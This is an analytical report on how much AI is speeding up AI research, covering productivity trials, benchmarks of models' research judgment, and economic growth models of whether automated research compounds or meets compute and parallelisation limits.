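|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 times as fast |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 times as fast |
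| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 times as fast |

METR dates the change in Anthropic's trend to October 2025, when AI's contribution by this reckoning was still small. That fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at first. But if Anthropic's models improved at a steady, faster rate throughout the following year, the other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which would be a surprising coincidence. Progress may instead have kept speeding up during the year, with METR's 1.9 as the average. Or something else, such as experiment compute, may explain more of the speed-up over the whole period than METR thinks.

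### Self-reports and trials

Staff at Anthropic give much higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Cotra says that by November, staff were informally reporting about 12 times as much with the company's internal models. She was struck by how well this matched the tenfold uplift from the calculation. The match is weak support, because the calculation gives a threefold uplift under other reasonable assumptions, and staff can easily misjudge how much AI helps them.

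The March figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's official view. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold uplift would have slightly more than doubled software progress. But according to Kwa, Anthropic wrote in its April documentation for Mythos Preview that AI's effect fell "well short of" doubling the pace of progress and came mainly from engineering, not research judgment. The staff were most likely describing something narrower than labour uplift, such as their output on work that suits AI.

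People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic's staff have much more practice with AI and far better models, so a similar slowdown is very unlikely now. But the trial is a good reason not to take people's estimates of their own speed at face value.

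AI can also speed up work by more than it increases the work's value. If someone uses AI to build a chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken two days, the time saved looks enormous, but the chart may have been worth only ten minutes of their time. METR (2026) therefore asked survey respondents separately about the speed of their work and its value to their team.

METR has tried to measure the speed-up rather than rely on opinions, but its measurements have problems too. Starting in August 2025, it repeated its developer trial with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but both intervals included a slight slowdown. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work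 without AI. The trial probably underestimated the benefit, since AI would likely have helped these developers most. Other developers ran several agents at once, so METR could not tell how much time they had spent on each task.

Researchers can estimate the speed-up from transcripts of coding sessions without taking AI away from anyone. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 sessions by seven of its own staff. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff spent, so even the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report is within the range for some people on some work. But METR's figures leave out everything its staff did without the coding agent, and they count in full tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

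METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more promising design, which METR piloted in November. All participants had AI and worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and allowed each person eight hours of their own active work. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to give up AI, so the trial did not put off the people who rely on it most, and because the task was fixed, work that only looked valuable did not count.

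If Fable 5 improved every part of research by as much, software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast as with Opus 4.6 on the same experiment compute, a large gain from replacing one model with another. But AI learns this kind of task most easily, because a computer can measure a script's running time in minutes. METR had also already chosen the problem for the participants.

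## Whether larger models and more training produce research judgment

By late 2026 the best AI models design small experiments better than experts do, at least when a computer can score the results quickly. In most tests of other kinds of research judgment, such as recognising a good proposal or carrying a project through to a worthwhile result, they still do worse than people. A model can be good at one part of judgment and poor at another, so no single test can settle whether AI has research judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), for example, measures "experimental research taste", which covers designing and interpreting experiments but not choosing problems.

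### How training could produce judgment

Larger models might pick up judgment by imitation. Their pretraining text includes papers, textbooks and technical discussions, and a model predicts such text better if it has learned how researchers choose and interpret experiments. Judgment should then improve as pretraining loss falls, without any special effort. But papers mostly report what worked and leave out abandoned projects, from which researchers learn a great deal. Models also learn what is typical of their data, as one doctoral student told Field and colleagues, whereas the most valuable ideas are exceptions.

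Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks might teach judgment indirectly. To fix a difficult bug or prove a theorem, a model usually has to form several hypotheses, test the most promising one and drop it if it fails. Developers reward only the final result, but these habits could carry over to research that no computer can score. MIT Technology Review considers how far they carry over to be the central question about recent AI progress, according to Newsroom America.

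A company could also train a model directly on research by letting it run its own experiments and rewarding it for what it finds. This is affordable for small experiments. At $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume for a leading AI chip, a 40-hour experiment on one chip costs $100, so 100,000 practice runs would cost $10 million. But a two-week experiment on 1,000 chips costs $840,000, and 100,000 of those would cost $84 billion. A model could get far more practice at small experiments than at large ones, which matter most to AI companies. Jaffe and Sherburn think the leading laboratories may not yet be training for research judgment directly, so it could start to improve faster once they do.

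A sceptic can reply that people build research judgment by watching experiments, and that this judgment goes out of date as the field moves. Researchers at a leading laboratory see many runs that never appear in a paper, and they learn which methods that work at small scale also work at large scale. A model trained only on published work misses these lessons. The lessons also don't last, because a technique that helped last year's models may do nothing for a larger model with a different design. Judgment would then require a constant supply of new experiments, and it could improve only as fast as a company could run them.

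This is a strong argument against relying on imitation alone, although human judgment also goes out of date. The argument is weaker against a model with access to a company's records, because that model could read the logs of far more experiments than any person could follow.

### Designing experiments

TasteVal has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data, pretraining a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one they decided not to use. In that task, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, to make a small model as good as possible at predicting text in all nine. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but both languages count equally. The researcher must decide,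 for example, how many times to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter out spam.

The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. This tests the model's research judgment separately from its engineering skill. Each model makes six attempts at each task, and an attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to work with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models are compared with the best expert attempt.

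The main measure is how efficiently a model uses computing power:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing hours the model needs to reach the same score}}.$$

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Putting that model in charge of the experiments would help as much as doubling the chip's speed. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The interval is wide because results vary greatly between tasks, but its lower end is still above 1, the experts' level.

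The trend is harder to interpret because it depends on the measure. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (interval 1.7 to 5 months). Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final results regardless of how much computing they took, on a scale where a trivial solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1. On that scale, performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break.

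Both trends could come from the same steady improvement if experts make most of their progress early in a task and then slow down. While models were far behind, an expert could match them quickly. Matching o1's final result, for instance, took about 3 of the 40 hours. As models got close to the expert's final score, the expert needed many more hours to match each small improvement. At the steady pace, scores rise by about 15% every three months. If an extra 15% near the expert's level normally takes twice as much computing, the compute multiplier will double every three months even though scores keep rising at the same rate.

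In that case the savings in computing power would be real and would matter a great deal to a company short of chips. But the break would be weak evidence that judgment itself began improving almost five times as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found differences in how people and models work. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeats of the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which makes it easy to mistake luck for progress. People also usually tested one change at a time, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Recent models keep improving their work for longer. 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved after 30 hours of computing, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

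None of the models produced anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final solutions, and it found no component that was missing from the research literature. The same was true of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 72% combined known components, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. A five-day task on one chip may not require invention, so these results don't necessarily show that AI lacks originality.

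A researcher with good judgment should also be able to predict how some experiments will turn out and skip them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. The best models' errors are now about halfway between the error from simply guessing the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. Progress has been slow, and on the current trend models would not close 90% of this gap until October 2030. Models therefore seem to have become much more efficient at running experiments without becoming much better at predicting the results. That fits the sceptic's view that judgment comes from watching experiments, although it also shows that models can now learn a lot from the experiments they run.

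Extra thinking may help as well. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, and it began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain in efficiency. It also cost 53% more.

### Removing the score

Researchers seldom have a reliable automatic score and often have to invent their own measure of progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which they told the models that a score existed but not how to calculate it. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score.

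Opus 5 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when the models could see their scores and about 9.5 times as efficient when they couldn't. If Opus 5 had learned only to raise a visible score, it should have lost most of its lead when the score was hidden. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often built them from public data that resembled what it predicted the hidden test would contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the hidden score badly.

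This is fairly good evidence that skill at verifiable tasks carries over to closely related tasks. Those tasks still had a definite measure of success, and a model could roughly guess it. In much research, people don't agree on what counts as success until long after the work is finished.

### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can recognise a promising project before anyone carries it out. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

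Other researchers agreed with that choice about 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, matched it 60% of the time, and almost every other model did no better than chance.

The gap is uncertain, since each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way. Much of it also seems to come from models focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions said not to do. Opus 4.6 had written several proposals for each of 45 questions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is well below chance. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Developers could probably train this habit away.

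The human judgments used as the standard are not very reliable either. Before discussion, two researchers who had scored the same pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 77% applies only to the clearest cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people had spent around ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models, which could not search the web, could form a considered opinion.

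The results from Baig and colleagues suggest that companies may fail to teach models judgment by rewarding agreement with experts. When the researchers showed models examples of researchers' choices, some models improved and others got worse. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

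### Finding ideas and questions

Researchers' later work can be used to test an AI's research judgment without asking researchers for their opinions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

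A language model compared each proposal with similar papers on five points: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer matches count for more. A point on which a proportion $p$ of human papers match another human paper has a weight of $-\log_2 p$, so the weight would be 1 if half of them match and 4 if a sixteenth do.

Human papers score only 11% to 14% against one another, because few share an approach or a plan. The AI proposals reached about 18% of that human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. Even running 17 times as many agents made little difference.

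Lambert expects copies of the same model to propose similar solutions, but Zhong and colleagues found it easier to make agents' ideas varied than to make them match human researchers' ideas. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 agents different topics and let them read one another's proposals. In machine-learning systems, one of the four areas, the agents' ideas then scored 81% for diversity, close to the 85% for human papers. But they covered only 2.3% of the human ideas, compared with 13.6% for other human papers.

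An idea that nobody else pursued could still be good, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chances of success, and rated those that matched no human paper lowest. This makes it less likely that the agents had found good ideas that people had missed.

The comparison favours the human papers because a researcher writing in July 2026 could build on work from that spring, while the agents read nothing published after 2025. It is also limited evidence about the best AI, because several of the six models, including Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were small and cheap. Surprisingly, the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than newer ones that might have been trained on the 2026 papers. Either more recent training did not improve this part of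 judgment, or matching other people's papers is a poor way to measure it. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. This also avoids the need for experts, but it favours practical improvements that many other researchers can use.

Outside AI research, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist. Doctoral students and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing who had written which. The graders in this test, called SnyderBench, judged separately how convincingly each study would answer its question and how much people would learn from the answer.

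GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have done better than Snyder. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident of history or law separates cause from effect. Graders still mostly considered the models' research questions less valuable. The finding about questions is weak, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person came up with it. But the comparison was blind, so this would not easily explain the result unless the graders could guess which questions were human.

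### Whole research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kapoor's team, tested agents on every stage of research after choosing the question. The team took its questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was about detecting faults in a type of neural network. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

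The agents' first ideas were quite good. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They were weaker at deciding what to do about faults than at spotting them. AI reviewers criticised the drafts in dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

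Cong Lu, who helped create an automated research system called AI Scientist, blames part of the failure on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and procedures. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Nature*, Lu thinks a stricter scaffold would easily solve some of these problems. Kapoor's team had repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex and seen nearly all the same failures, so it's unlikely that one badly chosen scaffold was responsible. But this test doesn't fully answer Lu, because Codex is a general coding agent, not a system designed to guide research.

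The model's age is a more serious limitation. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier on TasteVal is about 2.7 times that of Opus 4.8, so a newer model might do better on the same test. Kapoor told *Nature* that the team was already testing stronger models and improving the scaffold. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although Kapoor's team considers the papers so poor that such bias could not have changed the verdict.

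METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of these designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its researchers. The rating is more informative for forecasting because it shows improvement on a task with no automatic score. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

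### Why the tests disagree

The table sorts the results by the part of judgment tested and by how quickly a model could find out whether it was right.

| Part of judgment | Test | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and interpreting experiments | TasteVal | Automatic score, usually within 10 minutes | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as experts |
| The same, with the score hidden | TasteVal, four tasks | Only the model's own tests | About half the usual efficiency |
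| Designing a study | SnyderBench | None | Most 2026 models better than Snyder |
| Choosing a question | SnyderBench | None | Mostly worse than Snyder, but graders disagreed |
| Choosing between proposals | TASTE | None | 60%, against 77% for researchers |
| Forming an idea | IdeaTaste | None | 18% of the human level |
| Carrying out a whole project | Kapoor's test | AI reviews, but no reliable score | 2/6 and 1/6 |
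| Designing an evaluation | METR's November update | No automatic score | "Borderline above the bar" |

Some of the same models did well on some tests and poorly on others, so the choice of models doesn't explain the split. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best human experts, and scored about the same when it wrote its own code. Yet its papers for Kapoor's test were clear rejections. Opus 5 slightly outperformed the experts on four of TasteVal's tasks but did no better than chance on TASTE.

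Fast feedback explains much of the difference. On TasteVal, a model that chooses a bad experiment usually finds out soon after the run ends and can try something else. In Kapoor's test, an agent could spend days on a poor research design and receive only critical reviews, which it then had to interpret.

The study designs in SnyderBench don't fit this pattern, since the models did better than Snyder without any feedback. But political scientists largely agree on what makes a causal study convincing, and a model can learns those rules from textbooks and papers. So AI seems to do well where the standard of success is clear, whether that standard is a score or a set of written rules. The weakest results come from tasks where the standard is vague. Even experts often disagree on those tasks, so a low score may reflect the model's poor judgment or the lack of a definite right answer.

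This also explains part of the disagreement between forecasters. Those who expect a sharp bend can cite TasteVal, sceptics can cite Kapoor's test and TASTE, and both can be right about what AI could do in 2026. They still disagree about how quickly the vaguer kind of judgment will improve and how much AI research needs it. In ronbodkin's model, slow progress in judging real value delays the bend by 20 months but doesn't prevent it.

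There is little evidence about that rate of improvement. TasteVal's trend covers three years, but only for experiments with a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn say forecasts using their trend are upper bounds if the ability to choose problems improves more slowly. METR's ratings for evaluation design show clear progress within a year, though on a single task. The most expensive judgments in AI research remain untested. Every TasteVal task runs on one chip, while a company deciding whether to scale up a new method has to predict how it will behave on thousands.

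## Whether faster research compounds or meets limits

AI research speeds itself up only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists have measured the same balance in other industries, from farming to computer chips, and found that difficulty usually grows faster. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, steady progress in those industries has needed an ever larger research effort. AI may differ because the product can itself do research.

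### Two equations for the race

Kwa reduced the race to two equations in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. One gives the rate $S'$ at which AI software becomes more efficient, and the other gives the share $f$ of research tasks that AI can do:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E_{hac})\big).$$

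| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Software efficiency, or how much AI a company gets from each unit of compute | Growing 5-fold a year in January 2026 |
| $L$ | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| $C$ | Compute, so that $CS$ is effective compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| $f$ | Share of research tasks that AI has automated | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
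| $\alpha$ | Return to labour | About 0.10 to 0.35 |
| $\zeta$ | Return to compute | About 0.52 to 0.88 |
| $\beta$ | Difficulty exponent: how fast improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| $v$ | How quickly extra effective compute turns into automation | About 0.24 to 0.67 |
| $E_{hac}$ | Effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks | Follows from $f$ in January 2026 |
| $\sigma$ | Logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1 | |

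People do only the tasks that AI can't. When AI takes over half of the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much effort into each of the rest, so $L/(1-f)$ doubles, where $L$ is human labor and $f$ is the share of tasks automated. At 90% automation, it is ten times as large as with none. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that nobody has to wait for it.

Dividing the first equation by $S$ gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

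$$\frac{S'}{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{-\beta}.$$

The last factor represents the growing difficulty. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%, unless the product of the other factors rises by 41% to compensate.

### When the loop speeds itself up

Kwa's model always leaves people something to do. To see whether the loop could sustain itself without them, suppose that AI supplies all the labour and compute stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so labour rises in proportion to $S$. The first equation then becomes

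$$S' \propto S^{\alpha} \cdot S^{1-\beta} = S^{1-\beta+\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{S'}{S} \propto S^{\alpha-\beta}.$$

Each doubling of $S$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\alpha-\beta}$, so growth speeds up only if the return to labour $\alpha$ exceeds the difficulty exponent $\beta$.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Change in growth rate per doubling of $S$ | Growth rate after ten doublings |
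|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 0.5 | Up 3.5% | 1.4 times the original |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Down 16% | 0.18 times |
| 0.21 (middle of Kwa's range) | 0.65 (middle of Kwa's range) | Down 26% | 0.05 times |

Progress slows in nearly every case within Kwa's ranges. The return to labour exceeds the difficulty only if $\alpha$ is close to its maximum of 0.35 and $\beta$ is close to its minimum of 0.3.

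Kwa's simulations still show enormous progress. By 2035, most of them have research output 300 to 3,000 times as high as in early 2026. Software becomes at least a thousand times as efficient, and the note gives both ten million and a hundred million as the upper end. In the median run, AI automates 99% of the research by 2032. Efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential, but it starts from a fivefold annual gain, and growing compute keeps raising it. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, compute grows 2.6-fold a year, which nearly doubles research output every year. Going from 50% automation to 99% gives a one-time increase in output of only about 2.3-fold. The fast progress in this model therefore comes more from buying chips than from AI speeding itself up.

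Passing the threshold would not guarantee a sharp bend either. Efficiency that grows fivefold a year doubles about every five months. With $\alpha$ at 0.55 and $\beta$ at 0.5, that growth rate would double only after efficiency had doubled twenty times, a millionfold improvement that would take about six years. A sharp bend from software alone would require either $\alpha$ well above $\beta$ or a very large jump in research labour when AI researchers take over from human ones.

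### Forethought's feedback loops

Forethought's researchers expect a large jump and see a fair chance of acceleration afterwards. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define $r$ as the number of times output doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. In Kwa's notation $r = \alpha/\beta$, so the condition is the same.

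They consider three feedback loops:

- **Software.** AI improves training methods, data and the tools around models. They put $r$ at about 1 or slightly higher, and think there is about a 50% chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips. Historical data suggest an $r$ of about 5 for all the inputs to chip research. Counting only human thinking lowers it to 3, and allowing for the more capable models that better chips make possible raises it to 6. It then has to come down again because the easy gains are running out. They still consider it comfortably above 1, with a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration.
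- **Chip production.** AI and robots build the factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in robot design pushes $r$ above 1. They give this loop 80%.

The values of $r$ add up when several loops run together, so the chance rises to 75% for software and chip technology combined, and to 90% for all three. These rough guesses leave out regulation and any other human decision to slow down. The two chip loops would be slower than the software loop, because new designs must be manufactured before anyone can use them.

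The evidence on software comes mostly from older kinds of program. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates that $r$ is 1.4 for training image-recognition systems (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. Eth and Davidson raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4 because better software also makes models more capable, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because compute would be fixed. They put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 30% to 60%.

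The middle of Kwa's ranges gives an $r$ of only about 0.3. Much of the gap comes from his assigning labour between 12% and 35% of the combined return to labour and compute. He also leaves out improvements in research judgment, and says progress after full automation could be faster than his model predicts if AI's judgment becomes superhuman. Forethought's figures include the benefit of smarter models as well as more numerous ones. Including it seems right in principle, but nobody has measured that benefit well.

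### Experiments need compute

Researchers disagree about how much $r$ should fall when compute is fixed. Eth and Davidson halve it. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for dividing it by about three, which puts it below 1. This difference may determine whether the software loop accelerates.

Both adjustments assume that extra labour always helps, if only a little. Many economists expect a ceiling instead, because beyond some point researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on. A standard formula for combining research compute $K$ with labour $L$, here with equal weights, is

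$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and $F$ approaches a ceiling of $K \cdot 2^{-1/\rho}$. This ceiling is 32 times the starting speed when $\rho$ is −0.2, close to the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, but only twice the starting speed when $\rho$ is −1. A ceiling of 30 would allow progress to accelerate very sharply before compute limited it, so a forecaster who calls compute a bottleneck says little about the next few years without also giving a value for $\rho$.

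In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. They collected wages, headcounts, chip prices and computing budgets for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers during that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs must be easy to swap.

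Whitfill and Wu measured how readily researchers and compute can replace each other, using the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other. Their simplest model gave 2.58. But experiments may need to be nearly as large as the best models to be informative, and those models kept growing. When they counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of raw compute, they got −0.10, which is statistically no different from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments. In that case, a software explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advanced, which they consider fairly implausible.

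The second estimate is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company throughout. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate reflects only how headcounts moved with prices and model size. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which model is correct.

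Eth and Davidson have several replies to the compute objection. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also plan more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. TasteVal's results on single chips offer some support for this.

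However, past software gains may have depended on growing compute without researchers noticing at the time. Epoch AI points out that much of the measured progress may come from a few methods that work better at larger scale, and much of the rest from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case they describe, capability equals $\min(A,T) \cdot T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until training compute increases. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have found other methods if compute had been fixed.

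### Training time and crowded research

Even with enough chips, a company has to wait for training runs to finish. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent one, as long as each run is shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total stays under $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ months, however many runs there are. At 75%, the limit is 8 months. But shortening runs uses up some of the gains in training efficiency. A company that made training 30 times as efficient could cut its runs to a third of their length, leaving only a tenfold gain for making the model stronger. Davidson roughly estimates that retraining would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

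Trammell (2026) argues more broadly, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that adding researchers helps only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Standard growth models leave out this limit, because they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

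In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly companies get better at using many researchers at once, for example through software that coordinates teams of agents. If this ability keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual predictions hold. If it grows more slowly than their number but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

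Lambert's doubts about managing 300 agents are an informal version of this, but Trammell is more optimistic about the initial effect of replacing human researchers with AI. AI agents can share code, results and even memories without any training, so the switch could bring a large one-time jump. No one knows how many more agents would be useful after that. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. The experiment would be cheap by the standards of the leading companies.

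### Tasks that stay human

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better AI could help research. A 1% improvement in technology gives a company $\eta$% more AI research from each unit of compute, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by $\mu$%. When tasks depend on one another, more AI labour on the automated tasks eventually adds very little, and progress then depends on how fast the human share shrinks.

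In Kwa's model, $v$ determines how quickly the human share of the work shrinks as effective compute rises. Suppose AI has automated 90% of the work. A tenfold rise in effective compute would cut the human share from 10% to about 6% with his lowest $v$, and to about 2% with his highest. Effective labour then grows roughly as $S^{v}$ instead of $S$, so software accelerates by itself only if $\alpha v$ exceeds $\beta$. Even the most favourable values in his ranges don't meet this condition, since they give 0.23 for $\alpha v$ and 0.3 for $\beta$. Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions, and the one that matters most is probably that humans always keep some of the work. If AI could take over the last few tasks, including expensive decisions about which methods to scale up, the weaker condition $\alpha > \beta$ would apply again.

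AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each taking half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute falls only by about half, because the other part still needs as much as before. Improvements to the low-level code that runs on chips are also limited. If the code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can get at most twice as fast. Because AI learns verifiable tasks fastest, such a spurt is quite likely, and in its first year it could look just like the start of runaway growth.

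### How strong the loop is now

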